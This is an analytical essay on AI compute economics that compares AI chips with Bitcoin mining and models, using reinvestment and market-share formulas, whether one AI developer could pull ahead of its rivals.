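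### How Google's own chips change its position

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, so it doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin on them. It still competes with Nvidia for factory capacity and memory. At the end of 2025, Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents of compute, nearly three times as much as OpenAI used.

Google doesn't give all of its AI compute to its own lab, Google DeepMind. It told investors that just over half of its machine-learning compute would go to its cloud business in 2026, and some of the rest runs search, ads and other products. Epoch therefore estimates that DeepMind had slightly less compute than OpenAI, although the intervals overlap so much that either could have had more. DeepMind's compute could grow quickly if Google gave it chips that cloud customers now use, but Google would lose the rental income and might have to break contracts.

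One of those customers is Anthropic, in which Google owned 13.7% after the November share sale. Google benefits from Anthropic's success as its landlord, chip vendor and shareholder, even though DeepMind competes with Anthropic for users. Bitmain also supplied machines to miners it competed with, but it didn't usually own a large part of them. Google may still gain overall if Anthropic outbids DeepMind for the next block of TPUs, so it has less reason to withhold chips than a company that only competed with Anthropic.

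Google's TPUs also limit how much any one vendor can charge. Anthropic runs its models on chips from Google, Amazon, Nvidia and AMD, and can move some work between them when one becomes too expensive. Large miners had fewer alternatives, since Bitmain machines provided most of their hashrate. But all four kinds of AI chip need advanced memory and manufacturing, so competition between their designers doesn't relieve a shortage of either. Google, the largest owner of AI chips, rented capacity from SpaceX in 2026, which suggests that even it didn't have enough.

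### Revenue, equity, debt and supplier finance

Anthropic now pays for most of its current compute from revenue, but outside money pays for much of the expansion. In the first nine months of 2026 it had revenue of $33.2 billion and an operating loss of $1.3 billion, so revenue covered about 96% of its operating costs, up from about a third a year earlier (calculated). It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. In November it and its founders sold shares to the public for $81.3 billion, with about $2 billion going to the founders. It raised another $26 billion privately from Google, Microsoft and five chip companies, including Nvidia, Micron and TSMC, so some of its suppliers were in effect helping to pay for their own sales. Epoch AI's *Will financing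 bottleneck AI compute* also traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's American data centers, much of which lenders arranged before its revenue rose sharply. OpenAI relies more on investors, since its losses grew in the second quarter. The five largest cloud companies were on course to spend more on buildings and equipment than their businesses brought in by the third quarter. Patel's firm expects the whole industry to invest about $11 trillion from 2024 to 2029, $6 trillion from companies' own cash and $5 trillion from debt.

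A company can use outside capital to catch up with a rival that has more revenue. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.5 billion and its reported cloud bill was $6.8 billion, so investors had to cover at least a third of the bill. A year later it was on course to have about as much capacity as OpenAI. Nvidia and Amazon accept money from investors as readily as money from customers, just as a newcomer to Bitcoin mining could buy the same machines with savings or a loan. Revenue still helps indirectly, because investors and lenders are more willing to back a company whose sales are growing. Lenders may charge higher interest rates as the sums increase. Patel thinks large technology companies could end up paying 8%, up from the 5% to 6% that Meta had recently paid.

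### Why AI chips have aged more slowly than mining machines

If Bitcoin's hashrate tripled while bitcoin's price stayed constant, each machine's share of mining income would fall by two thirds. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, yet chip rental prices rose in early 2026. Customers' spending on AI had evidently grown at least as fast as the supply of chips. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI’s most important number* (2026).

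Better software can also raise the value of an old chip. Patel recalls that OpenAI lost money on every request when it ran GPT-4 on Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Newer models earn several times what their chips cost to rent. Patel has argued elsewhere that an H100 was worth more in 2026 than three years earlier. A mining machine can't improve in this way, because a hash is worth the same whoever computes it.

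Rental prices support a weaker version of that claim. According to Epoch, a one-year H100 rental cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to the low $2s in 2024. If the price was still between $2.10 and $2.30 at the start of 2026, a 30% rise would have brought it to between $2.73 and $2.99, close to the 2023 price but not above it. An hour on an H100 may have been worth more to Anthropic than to any developer in 2023, but the market price didn't show that.

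Even at the same rent, a three-year-old chip should sell for less than a new one because it has fewer years left. Suppose an H100 works for five years and costs about 15 cents an hour to run (calculated from Epoch's data center costs). A new one renting for $3 an hour would earn a margin of $2.85 an hour for five years. After three years, the rent would have to rise to about $7.30 an hour for the remaining two years to earn as much as those five, before discounting. If the chip worked for eight years, the rent would have to rise to about $4.70. None of the rental figures are close to either price.

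The chips have still held their rental income far better than the pace of technical progress would suggest. Epoch estimates that AI chips provide about 30% more computing per dollar each year. If rents had followed that trend from $3 an hour in 2023, an H100 would have rented for about $1.37 an hour by 2026, roughly half the estimated price. The difference reflects the chip shortage, and it could disappear if factories caught up with demand or customers spent less.

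In that case the owners of H100s would earn much less, but few would switch them off to save electricity, because a rent of $1.37 is about nine times the running cost. Bitcoin miners with 30-joule machines and power at 5 cents, by contrast, were earning less than their electricity cost in March 2026. An owner short of power might still replace H100s with newer chips. On Epoch's figures, a megawatt runs about 690 H100s, or enough of Nvidia's GB200 chips to do the work of 1,210 H100s, which is about 76% more computing.

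## Whether reinvestment could let one AI developer pull away

Unlike the reward for Bitcoin mining, customers' spending on AI can grow, but OpenAI, Anthropic and their rivals all reinvest, so growth alone gives none of them a larger share. One of them could pull away if a lead in compute also brought it more revenue per chip or faster research. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes such a cumulative advantage, in which compute leads to better models, which attract customers, whose payments fund the next round of infrastructure. Whether the lead widens depends on how strong this feedback is.

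### Constant and accelerating growth

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) considers how a single country might come to produce nearly all of the world's output without fighting anyone. The argument starts from how growth depends on size. If two companies of size 1.5 and 1 both double every year, they reach 3 and 2 after one year, then 6 and 4 after two. The larger company adds more each year, but it stays 1.5 times as large as the smaller one.

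Forethought expects growth to accelerate once AI can do both mental and physical work, because output could then buy more labor, which would produce more output. Larger economies would grow by a higher percentage than smaller ones. Suppose, for example, that a company grows at a rate equal to the square of its size. If it starts at size S₀, its size at time t is

S₀/(1 − S₀t)

| Time | Larger company | Smaller company | Ratio |
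|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 2.5 | 6 |

Both companies follow the same rule, and the smaller one falls behind only because it started smaller. The formula makes the larger company infinitely large at time 0.67, so it can describe only a limited period.

It also assumes that each company grows only from its own resources. Forethought points out that countries trade, so a trading bloc grows as a unit. Suppose the company of size 1.5 faces three companies of size 1 that pool their resources. By time 0.2, the leader has grown to 2.1 and the group to 7.5, so the leader's share of the total has fallen from 33% to 22%. A country would therefore need more than half of the world's output to outgrow everyone else. The United States has about a quarter, but Forethought thinks it could pass half if it led in AI, since Britain's share of world output grew eightfold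 during the industrial revolution.

Forethought is more convinced by the objection that copying a technology is easier than inventing it. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model partly with training techniques from American companies, and OpenAI made its o1 model easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of the results. To prevent copying, a country would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales abroad. Forethought concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort.

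A single company would be better coordinated than a country, but Forethought still considers it unlikely to succeed. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. It might get one by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI compute. Before a rival caught up, it would also have to gain control of more than half of the world's machines, factories and other productive capital, which Forethought values at about $400 trillion. No company could buy that much, so it would have to build machines that build more machines.

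If the company started with $1 trillion of such machines, it would need to double them every month to reach $512 trillion in nine months. Forethought had estimated that doubling would take about a year in the period just after AI matches people at most work. At that pace, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. In a later note, Forethought says the calculation should assume the more capable AI that would exist after a burst of automated research, which makes rapid doubling more plausible.

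Some critics think Forethought overestimates how much copying would help rivals. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, rivals who needed months to take apart a new product would finish long after it was obsolete. Their own AI would speed up the copying, but if it was six months behind, it might be far weaker at a time of such rapid progress. Critics also disagree about suppliers. ASML could reject the leader's terms and wait for another developer to catch up, unless the leader could replace ASML within months.

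### A contest for a fixed supply of chips

Forethought's company scenario depends on one developer buying most of the world's compute. The following model illustrates when a developer could do that with reinvested revenue alone.

Two developers compete for a fixed number of chips. In each round they spend all their revenue on chips, and at the end of the round the chips wear out. The chip price adjusts until every chip is sold, so a developer with 60% of the two companies' combined revenue gets 60% of the chips. Revenue is proportional to compute raised to the power k. Doubling a developer's compute doubles its revenue if k is 1, multiplies it by 2.8 if k is 1.5, and multiplies it by 1.7 if k is 0.8. A developer with a share s of the chips in one round has a share of

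s^k / (s^k + (1 − s)^k)

in the next. The table shows the leader's share.

| Round | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 58% | 60% | 61% | 65% |
| 2 | 56% | 60% | 62% | 71% |
| 5 | 53% | 60% | 66% | 96% |

A lead widens when k is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Forethought's example of accelerating growth corresponds to a k of 2, and ordinary exponential growth to a k of 1. Durable chips slow the process. If half of them lasted into the next round, a leader with a k of 1.5 would reach 62% after one round instead of 65%.

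Total customer spending does not appear in the formula. If customers paid both developers twice as much, both would bid twice as much for the same chips, and chip prices would double. In this model, a growing market raises chip vendors' revenue but doesn't change how the chips are divided between the developers.

The leader can pull away with less than half of the chips, as long as its rivals compete separately. If k is 1.5 and three developers have 40%, 30% and 30% of the chips, the leader's share rises to 43% in the next round. If the two smaller developers merged, they would start with 60%, and the former leader's share would fall to 35% in the next round.

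A smaller developer could also hold its position with a better product or outside money. When k is 1.5, a developer with 40% of the chips keeps that share if it earns 22% more than the leader would from the same compute, or if investors add 22% to its revenue and the leader raises nothing. When k is 1, any lasting difference in products eventually determines which developer leads. If the smaller developer earned 25% more from the same compute, the leader's share would fall from 60% to 55% after one round and 49% after two.

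### How many competitors can stay in

Arnosti and Weinberg prove a related result in the 2018 version of their paper on mining. Each participant decides once how much to invest, and a prize of fixed size is divided in proportion to investment raised to a power, written here as k. A participant with a share x of the prize keeps investing until another dollar would bring back only a dollar. At that point, its spending as a fraction of the prize is

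k × x × (1 − x)

It takes part only if this is no more than x, the fraction it wins, so x must be at least 1 − 1/k. There can therefore be at most 1 + 1/(k − 1) participants.

| k | Smallest possible share | Most participants |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 21 |
| 1.1 | 9.1% | 11 |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 3 |
| 2 | 50% | 2 |

When k is above 2, no stable set of investments exists, because each participant would want to invest either slightly more than its largest rival or nothing.

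In Arnosti and Weinberg's model, up to three competitors can survive when k is 1.5, whereas reinvestment at the same k leaves one of two developers with nearly all the chips. Arnosti and Weinberg's participants stop investing when it is no longer profitable, but the two developers spend everything they earn. Real AI developers can spend less or more than they earn.

Size can protect a participant even from a more efficient rival. In one of Arnosti and Weinberg's examples, k is 2 and two participants share the prize equally. A third participant whose costs are 29% lower gains nothing by joining them.

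Bitcoin's rules keep k close to 1 because miners win blocks in proportion to their hashrate. Larger miners still have small advantages. They can power and cool each machine more cheaply, and they lose fewer rewards when two miners find a block at nearly the same time. The network keeps only one of those blocks, usually the one the next block builds on, and a large miner is more likely to find that next block. AI has no rule that ties revenue to compute in this way, so k depends on customers, rivals and technology.

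### Whether more compute brings more revenue per chip

A developer can use extra chips to serve more customers or to train better models. As long as customers are waiting, extra serving capacity raises revenue proportionally, so k is 1. k rises above 1 if better models let the developer charge more for each hour of computing, and falls if it has to cut prices to sell the extra output.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates that help gauge the size of these effects. It measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. By its figures, 50% more training compute adds about 2.6 points (calculated). If customers would pay 5% more for each point, k would be about 1.3. But if the developer also had to cut its prices by a fifth every time its output doubled, k would drop back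 to 1. The 5% increase and the one-fifth price cut are only examples.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyzes 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It attributes 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute and concludes that a company is unlikely to stay ahead without better access to compute.

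That result is less informative about a contest between two leading developers. Training compute differed by a factor of nearly 5,000 between the best models early and late in the period, while leading rivals are usually much closer. By Mertens and colleagues' estimates, 50% more compute would raise a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, from 70% to about 73% (calculated). A rival with better methods could make up that difference. Even after adjusting for developer and release date, models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom.

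Private methods could raise k if larger developers were better at finding them. Mertens and colleagues found lasting differences between companies, and some developers of smaller models used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as others. But developers of larger models were not more efficient. They were estimated to be less efficient, although the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant.

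Anthropic earned about 66 cents for each dollar of its reported cloud bill in 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, when it was much larger, it earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute spending, although the figure fell in the third quarter. The earlier rise could reflect a high k, but models and software were also improving across the industry, so one company's history isn't enough to separate the effect of its size from the effect of time.

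Comparing two developers at the same time avoids this problem. OpenAI began 2026 with about 1.5 times as much compute as Anthropic, a gap that forecasters expected to close by the end of the year. In August, the two companies were together earning at a pace of $105 billion a year. Subtracting Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $68 billion leaves about $37 billion for OpenAI, although the periods don't match exactly. Anthropic was therefore earning nearly twice as much as OpenAI, despite starting the year with less compute. A high k can't explain that, so differences in products or customers must have outweighed OpenAI's lead in chips.

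Usage data could also give a leader an advantage, since developers can use customers' requests and ratings to improve their models. In the economic model of *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), the market tips towards monopoly once this effect is strong enough relative to how quickly old data loses value. The paper suggests that AI has moved in this direction as developers rely more on human feedback and AI-generated training data. But a leader benefits only if it attracts enough of the usage, and on at least one large marketplace, usage has become less concentrated.

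### When AI speeds up research

AI can also strengthen the loop by helping to develop its successors. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that for this to make progress accelerate without more compute or staff, each extra point on the capabilities index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by 9% since coding agents appeared. They are very uncertain, but they think the gain per point has been rising. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

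The threshold is lower for a company that also reinvests growing revenue. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, progress accelerates when the strengths of the research loop and the revenue loops add up to more than 1. A 9% research return contributes about 0.6, so the revenue loops have to contribute the other 0.4. Each extra point would then need to raise the company's revenue by only about 7%, compared with 17% if AI didn't help with research (calculated from their formula, counting only revenue spent on training compute).

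This formula assumes the company can buy more chips without raising their price. OpenAI and Anthropic were already pushing up chip rents in 2026, so their revenue would buy less than the formula implies. The formula also leaves out the chips needed to serve customers, which bring in revenue even if models stay the same.

Acceleration would widen a lead only if rivals lacked access to whatever caused it. A competitor that learned the same methods or bought access to the leader's coding agents would speed up too. A developer with less revenue could also fund its research with money from investors, who, according to Cunningham and colleagues, have largely financed AI developers' budgets.

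### Whether rivals are catching up

Rivals have been getting closer to the leader in public comparisons of models. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, used ratings from LM Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026, and the gap to the fiftieth shrank by 66%. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader grew by a factor of 2.4. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a model 100 points ahead wins about 64% of comparisons.

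Raman and colleagues also measured how quickly developers catch up in individual skills such as coding and math. A developer that was 10 points further behind the best rival in a skill improved by 4.8 points more in that skill with its next release. Ten of the 12 developers they examined showed this pattern. Random errors in the ratings can look like catching up, because an unusually low score tends to be followed by a higher one, but Raman and colleagues found that this could not explain the whole effect. Their theoretical explanation is diminishing returns, which leave a lagging developer with easier improvements to make.

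Votes on short answers may miss the differences that matter most to paying customers, such as whether a model can finish a long programming task. One useful check is usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives apps access to many companies' models and publishes how much text each model processes. The effective number of developers in use grew by a factor of 2.7 between January 2025 and August 2026, according to Raman and colleagues. This is the number of equally popular developers that would produce the same concentration of usage.

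*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of supply chains and industrial policy, reports that Chinese open-weight models had about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, compared with 33% for American developers. Many companies can run the same open-weight model and compete on price, so its developer may earn little revenue even from a large share of usage. OpenRouter also covers only part of the market.

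Business spending on language models is far more concentrated than these usage figures suggest. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites the following estimates.

| Developer | Share of spending, 2023 | Share of spending, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 12% | 40% |
| OpenAI | 50% | 27% |
| Google | 7% | 21% |

Economists often measure market concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding the results. *Artificial Intelligence* gives AI developers a score of around 490 based on the number of frontier models released in 2025, well below the 1,800 it uses as the threshold for a highly concentrated market. The three companies' shares of business spending give at least 2,693 for 2023 and at least 2,770 for 2025 (calculated). Business spending therefore stayed concentrated, but the leader changed. OpenAI had half of this spending in 2023 and lost nearly half of that share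 by 2025, even though Epoch AI's central estimate still gave it the most compute of any developer at the end of 2025. The spending figures exclude consumer subscriptions.

Businesses also tend to add suppliers instead of replacing them. According to *The Multi-Lab Enterprise*, only 11% of teams changed their model provider in a year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already used. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once. A new developer can therefore win some of a customer's work without persuading it to drop its existing supplier. The same habits protect an established developer from losing a customer completely after one disappointing release.

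Price competition would reduce the reward for a lead. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two developers that first choose how capable to make their models and then set prices. Competition can make their revenue grow more slowly as their models improve, because lower prices pass some of the benefit to customers. However, *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter data, found that price alone has so far explained little about model usage, but predicts that customers will become more sensitive to price as models become equally good.

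### Growing demand, different products and choosy vendors

When chips are short, as they were in 2026, a rich AI developer can hold back its rivals by signing contracts for chips that they then can't buy. A miner's purchase reduces other miners' income but, except when machines are scarce, rarely stops them from buying machines too.

Growing demand, however, helps the smaller developers. Fradkin found that some new models mainly attracted new users, while others took usage from competitors. A developer whose share is falling can still earn more each year and attract investment, whereas a miner with a falling share earns fewer bitcoins unless fees rise enough to compensate. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected several developers to gain together, with the two or three largest each using 15% to 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. The leaders' advantage over other developers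 would then grow without any one leader pulling away from the rest.

Differences between products make it easier for several developers to survive. Hashes are interchangeable, but a customer may want one model for coding and another for writing. In a theoretical example by Raman and colleagues, two developers are each four times as productive as the other at improving a different skill, and each invests only in the skill where it leads. Actual developers specialize much less. Raman and colleagues compared developers' relative strengths in eight categories, and only 29 of 104 combinations of developer and category were above expectations in every quarter or below them in every quarter. Overall specialization rose and then fell.

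Vendors may not sell to whoever offers the most. A chip vendor with one dominant customer would have to accept that customer's terms, so it has some reason to reserve chips for smaller developers. In the model, if vendors always reserved 40% of the supply for the smaller developer, the leader would stay at 60% even with a k of 1.5. But vendors can also favor a leader, and the chip companies that invested in Anthropic were evidently willing to help a fast-growing customer grow.

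Governments can restrict sales as well. The United States limits exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Dean expected China's share of the world's AI compute to stay at around 12%. Chinese developers' large share of OpenRouter usage shows that they could produce popular models with far less compute, but not that they could earn enough from them to outbid American developers for chips if the United States allowed them to try.

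### Selling the best model or keeping it

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a period when people directed AI research and developers sold most of their best models. Those who expect one developer to pull away can argue that both conditions might change. A leader could keep its best model private and use it for research. Rivals could then not train on its answers or use it in their own work, and a ranking of public models would not show how far behind they were. If the private model made research much faster, the lead could grow before rivals knew what to copy.

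A developer that keeps its best model private gives up the income that model would bring. It has less money to bid for chips, while rivals can sell their best models to the customers it turned away. The developer could sell an older model, as long as that model was still better than anything its rivals offered. With a lead of only a few months, it would soon have to release the newer model or start losing revenue. Investors could cover the shortfall, but the developer would have to convince them that its private lead was real, and some of what it told them might reach its rivals.
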